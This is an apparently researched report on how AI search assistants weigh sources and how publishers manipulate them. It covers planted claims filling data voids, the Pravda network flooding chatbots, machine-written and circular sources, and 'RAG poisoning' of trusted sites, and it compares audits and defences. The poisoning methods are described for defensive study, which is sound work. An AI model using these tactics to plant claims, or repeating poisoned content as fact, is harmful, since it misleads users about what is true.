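| Librarians: the source has the right kind of authority | Sixth layer, if sources conflict | Cases where an ordinary person knows best |
| Librarians: the answer admits what the search didn't find | Reward for declining to answer | Partial gaps |

"None" means only that no reward described here covers the rule. Because no reward covers noticing a stake, an answer that accurately reports the two drug companies' separate trials from the earlier example could earn a 7 without mentioning the companies' stake in the results.

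A reward for lateral reading should be practical to build, at least for identifying a site's owner. A developer could collect sites whose backers are already known and check whether the model identifies them. For minimumwage.com, the model would have to name the public relations firm behind the site and cite a page that the firm doesn't control. Human graders in Wineburg and McGrew's study agreed closely on this kind of question. The collection would also need obscure or new sites, so that the model couldn't rely on memory.

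The reward should also depend on how the model uses what it finds, because a model rewarded only for running a background search may learn to run one every time and ignore the result. A second check could measure whether the model tells the user about the owner's stake when that stake affects the claim. To discourage needless searches, the developer could include questions for which the owner doesn't matter and deduct a little for each extra search.

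### What developers have published

AI developers' published instructions on sources vary widely in detail. OpenAI's sample search prompt, quoted in the first section, is fairly general. The WebGPT paper includes a more detailed list of criteria given to contractors in order of priority. Contractors first considered whether an answer contained unsupported information, then whether it answered the main question. Additional helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material ranked lower. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or had a reliable reference, so an unreliable reference should have counted against the answer on the most important criterion.

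Zhao and colleagues published the full instructions for their judge. When sources conflict, the judge should rank official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, corporate communications and personal blogs. It should also favour newer sources when facts change quickly, and sources that directly confirm a claim over those that predict it.

This ranking works well for the question about drug approval. It could fail in the earlier example of the flooded town, where a resident's blog may be better evidence that the siren didn't sound than a statement from the office responsible for the siren. An instruction to first consider what each source could have known and what it stood to gain would handle both cases better than a fixed order.

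These documents describe research projects and sample code, so they don't show which rules the companies' current assistants follow. Publishing exact instructions is still useful because outsiders can test them on cases like the siren and propose better wording. Nakano and colleagues wrote that they didn't expect everyone to agree with their decisions about which sources to trust. They called for researchers from different disciplines to help develop criteria that are practical and "epistemically sound".

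## Manipulated, copied and machine-written sources

Publishers can also read source standards, and those who want AI systems to cite them have a reason to design their pages around the criteria those systems use. They may plant a false claim, copy it across many sites or generate pages by machine. Many of these tactics work best in the data voids described earlier.

### An invented contest

In 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact, he recalls in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out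 that almost nobody had been searching for the topic, so a single page could dominate the results.

Companies use the same weakness to sell things. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. He doesn't name the study, so the figure is hard to check.

A student using the CRAAP test on Germain's page would find a named author, a recent date and plenty of detail. Looking up the author could make the page seem more credible, because he really works for the BBC. Wikipedia's rule on self-published sources would rule the page out, since its claim is self-serving and also about other people. Fact-checkers would catch it too, because they look for better coverage and nobody else had reported the contest. In a search trajectory, this kind of failure looks like an answer whose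 details all come from one recent page, written by somebody who benefits from them.

Planted claims can also be about famous people. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), groups that plant false claims on Reddit once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Few people get more press coverage than Trump, but hardly any genuine article would mention him and rabies together. A search for both words may therefore have returned mostly planted posts, much as searches for "engineered famine" did in Aslett's experiment.

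### How much propaganda reaches the answers

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argued that its real audience is AI systems. They reported a NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network had 150 sites and had spread at least 207 false claims.

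Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and the explanation. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda cast doubt on the claim or called it disputed. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for wording them to get past safety filters, and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from those that identified it as disinformation.

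They concluded that chatbots cite these sites because nobody else covers the topic, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation. All 34 answers that cited the network were to narrow questions. But 10 of the 13 questions were narrow, so about 26 of those answers would have come from narrow questions even if narrowness made no difference. Three broad questions are too few to show whether it does.

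The two explanations are also compatible, because a data void is a weakness and flooding it with articles exploits it. Ridl, a website about Russian politics, likewise argues that the two audits don't contradict each other.

Several newer audits have used different questions:

- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked chatbots 300 questions in five languages.
- The think tank Demos took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Euronews (2026) describes as a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports the results for 3,000 answers from five models.
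- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga.

| Audit | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
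|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Repeats a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supports a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | Supports or amplifies a false claim | About 17% |
| GDI | Repeats a contested or false claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
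| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Cites a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

These rates depend mostly on the questions each audit used and how it counted the answers. GDI's figures are much lower, about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral, if they count only answers that presented the claim as true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested chatbots with 30 questions about recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to its headline.

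The Latvian study, the largest, fits neither side of the dispute well. The Pravda network made up only 1% of the hostile citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, usually on well-documented topics, so data voids don't explain them either. The researchers mainly blame the way assistants retrieve pages in Russian. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified sources as state-owned.

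An outlet rating would catch most of these citations, because state broadcasters such as RT don't hide who owns them, but many assistants apparently don't apply one. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports a Reporters Without Borders finding that most chatbots give users access to content from outlets under EU sanctions. A developer who audits only English answers would miss much of the problem.

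Prigozhin's foundation is harder to rate because it presents itself as a charity. Lateral reading suits this case because others have written about the foundation's founder and the sanctions against it. In the Demos results, 31% of the answers used the foundation's claims without attribution, which suggests that models often skip this step or don't report what they find.

### What silence is worth

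One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Claude replied that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media quoting the Russian Defence Ministry, and that it could find no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitors. Mistral's eight answers ranged from saying there was no evidence of the capture to presenting it as fact.

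Claude traced the claim to its origin and also reported who had stayed silent, which can be evidence too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a village has fallen. The ministry would announce its capture 95% of the time if it had fallen and 30% of the time if it hadn't, so the announcement raises the probability to 44%. Suppose also that independent monitors would report a real capture 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Their silence then has its own likelihood ratio:

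ratio for silence = (1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.11

This lowers the probability to about 8%. A lack of reports is informative only if someone would normally report the event and the system would find the report. The system often misses such reports because reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI companies' crawlers, according to research cited in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study of machine-written sources.

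GDI also tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34, too few to show a difference). One possible reason is that sites not on the blocklist carried the same claims.

Citation logs can miss such failures. Claude searched the web in two ways during GDI's test, only one of which produced citations, so the auditors had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used. A developer should therefore log every page the model retrieves.

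### Pages written by machines

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) measured how often AI systems cite AI-written text. The researchers put 712 questions from real users about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their consumer websites. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which labelled 3,056 (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

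They first tested the detector on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts that they generated with recent models, and it got all 400 right. It did worse on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-written articles, missing 31% of them, if AI did write all 105. These error rates allow a rough correction:

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

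If the detector misses 31% of machine-written texts and never flags human ones, the true share would be 0.16/0.69, or 23%. It flagged none of the 200 human texts in the tests, but its false alarm rate could still be about 1.5%, which would lower the estimate only to 22%. A bigger uncertainty is whether the detector works equally well on government pages and advocacy sites, which the tests did not include.

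Copilot had the highest share of citations to AI-generated pages at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). The researchers appear to have counted pages as human-written when they couldn't extract the text, so these shares are probably too low. The study didn't check whether the AI-generated pages were accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos stress that such pages aren't necessarily poor.

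Outlet ratings are badly suited to this problem. The AI-generated pages in the sample came from 1,754 domains, two thirds of which had only one such page. Some of the pages were on respected sites, including the Times of India and PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers. SourceBench would give every page in that archive full marks for domain authority because its address ends in ".gov".

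The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found that none disclosed AI use, so a ranking formula that penalises AI-generated pages would first need a detector.

Careless publishers sometimes leave evidence that they used a language model. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines 84 propaganda websites and finds leftover instructions to a language model in articles on 50 of them. One article included a note confirming that it followed the instruction "Talk About Putin Positively". A surface check can easily find such text, but publishers can remove it just as easily once somebody looks for it.

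Checking whether a page gives evidence that a reader can trace would be more useful than checking whether a machine wrote it. A machine-written summary that links to a real trial can lead the system to that trial. A fluent page with no traceable evidence should add little support to a claim, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a system relies heavily on such pages, an audit would find many statements sourced to domains that the system cites only once.

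### When a claim becomes its own proof

Suppose an anonymous editor adds a false founding date to a company's Wikipedia article. A newspaper copies the date without saying where it came from. Another editor later notices that the date has no citation and adds the newspaper article. Wikipedia now appears to have a reliable source for the date, and anyone who checks the newspaper against Wikipedia finds that they agree. An AI system that cites both appears to have two respectable sources, but both took the date from the same anonymous edit.

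Wikipedia doesn't allow its editors to cite Wikipedia or sites that copy it, but they can't apply that rule when a newspaper hides that it took a claim from Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the newspaper's reliability rating makes the mistake more convincing, and lateral reading often leads back to Wikipedia. The best check is to compare the date of the newspaper article with the date the claim first appeared on Wikipedia, which a program can find because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. A citation that is newer than the statement it supports is a warning sign, though the editor may have had a good source and neglected to cite it.

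The loop is harder to detect when it starts with an AI answer. An assistant invents a figure, a website publishes it, and another assistant finds the website and cites it. The first conversation is private, so nobody can look up where the figure came from. The conditions for this loop already exist. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's sample, the detector flagged 28 cited pages from Factually, a site that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". Only seven other domains had as many flagged pages.

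A correction can strengthen a false claim by repeating it. After Germain revealed his trick, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article about another invented contest, with herself as the winner. An AI tool still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated the original claim, although the BBC article said it was false. This is his guess about a single case, but it fits the evidence that repetition sways language models.

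In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied four Chinese AI platforms and tried to predict which of the brands mentioned in the cited pages would appear in the answers. The best predictor was how many of those pages mentioned the brand. This is a correlation, and good products may simply get more mentions, but it gives marketers a reason to spread copies of pages that mention their brand.

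### How the checks compare

| Problem | Surface checks | Outlet ratings | Lateral reading | Tracing to origin | Sign in logs or audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claim on a personal page | Miss it | Usually have no rating for the page | Finds no better coverage | Finds one origin, with a stake | All details come from one recent page |
| Open state media | Miss them | Catch them | Catches them | Finds the government behind the claim | Citation rates differ sharply between languages |
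| Disguised propaganda site | Miss it | Catch it once someone has listed it | Catches it if others have written about it | Often finds state media | Unfamiliar sites carry the same story |
| Machine-written page | Catch only careless mistakes | Miss it on mixed or obscure sites | Identifies the publisher, not how it wrote the page | Shows whether real evidence lies behind the page | Many domains cited only once |
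| Circular sourcing | Miss it | Make it look more credible | May lead back to Wikipedia | Catches it if the dates survive | The citation is newer than the statement |

Tracing reports to their origin does best in this comparison, but it takes the most work, and publishers can adapt by rewording copies until software no longer detects them. A system could therefore count a report as separate only if the page shows original reporting, such as a named witness or a document. Publishers can invent witnesses too, but this takes more effort than paraphrasing and is easier to expose.

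Surface checks are the easiest to defeat. A publisher can get past outlet ratings by buying a rated site, as happened with CNET, or by placing material on a site that other people trust. Demos calls the second tactic "RAG poisoning" when the aim is to influence chatbots that search the web. Defeating lateral reading requires changing what others have written about the publisher, which is difficult for a well-known organisation but unnecessary for a new one with no history.

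Combining two checks helps less when they miss the same bad pages. If each check misses 30% of bad pages, together they miss 9% if their misses are unrelated, but 30% if they miss exactly the same pages. Outlet ratings and lateral reading both depend on somebody having already written about the publisher, so a new site can get past both.

### What the defences shut out

The simplest defence is to accept only established sources. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's sample, the 25 most-cited domains contained 2.9% of the AI-generated pages, so limiting the engines to those domains would have removed nearly all such pages, but also 76% of all citations. If pages were distributed roughly as citations were, the detector had classified about four in five of the excluded pages as human-written. The 25 domains also include Reddit and YouTube, so how often a domain is cited is a poor measure of its reliability.

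Such a rule hurts new, local and specialist publishers most. In the earlier example of the flooded town, a two-month-old local news site might be the only outlet to interview residents who say the siren never sounded. If the system excludes that site, the only remaining source may be the office responsible for the siren.

Large publishers and brands already have an advantage. Zhen and colleagues cite one study in which household names appeared in 73% of relevant AI answers in English and small brands in 11%, and another that found a bias towards "already prominent voices". A preference for established outlets would probably widen this gap. It would also be a particular problem in small countries, whose press Einarsson and colleagues describe as thin and easier for outsiders to influence. These countries may have few established outlets, and a false story can spread before any of those outlets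 checks it.

Filtering by language would be just as crude. A developer alarmed by the Latvian results could exclude Russian-language news, but this would also remove The Insider, which publishes in Russian and English and reported the investigation into sanctioned outlets.

Limiting what an unfamiliar source can support is a defence that takes less work. The system could use the new local site for what residents told its reporters, name the site in the answer, and look for a second, independent source before accepting a claim that could do serious harm. It could also reserve a few places among the candidate pages for unrated publishers and investigate those publishers before citing them. If each investigation meant reading six background pages, three such places would add 18 pages to a search.

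To test a defence, developers can collect true stories that small or new outlets reported first, and false stories that began on similar sites. They would run the system on both sets with the defence on and off, using the web as it was on the day each story appeared. They could then weigh how many false stories the defence stops against how many true ones it also stops.
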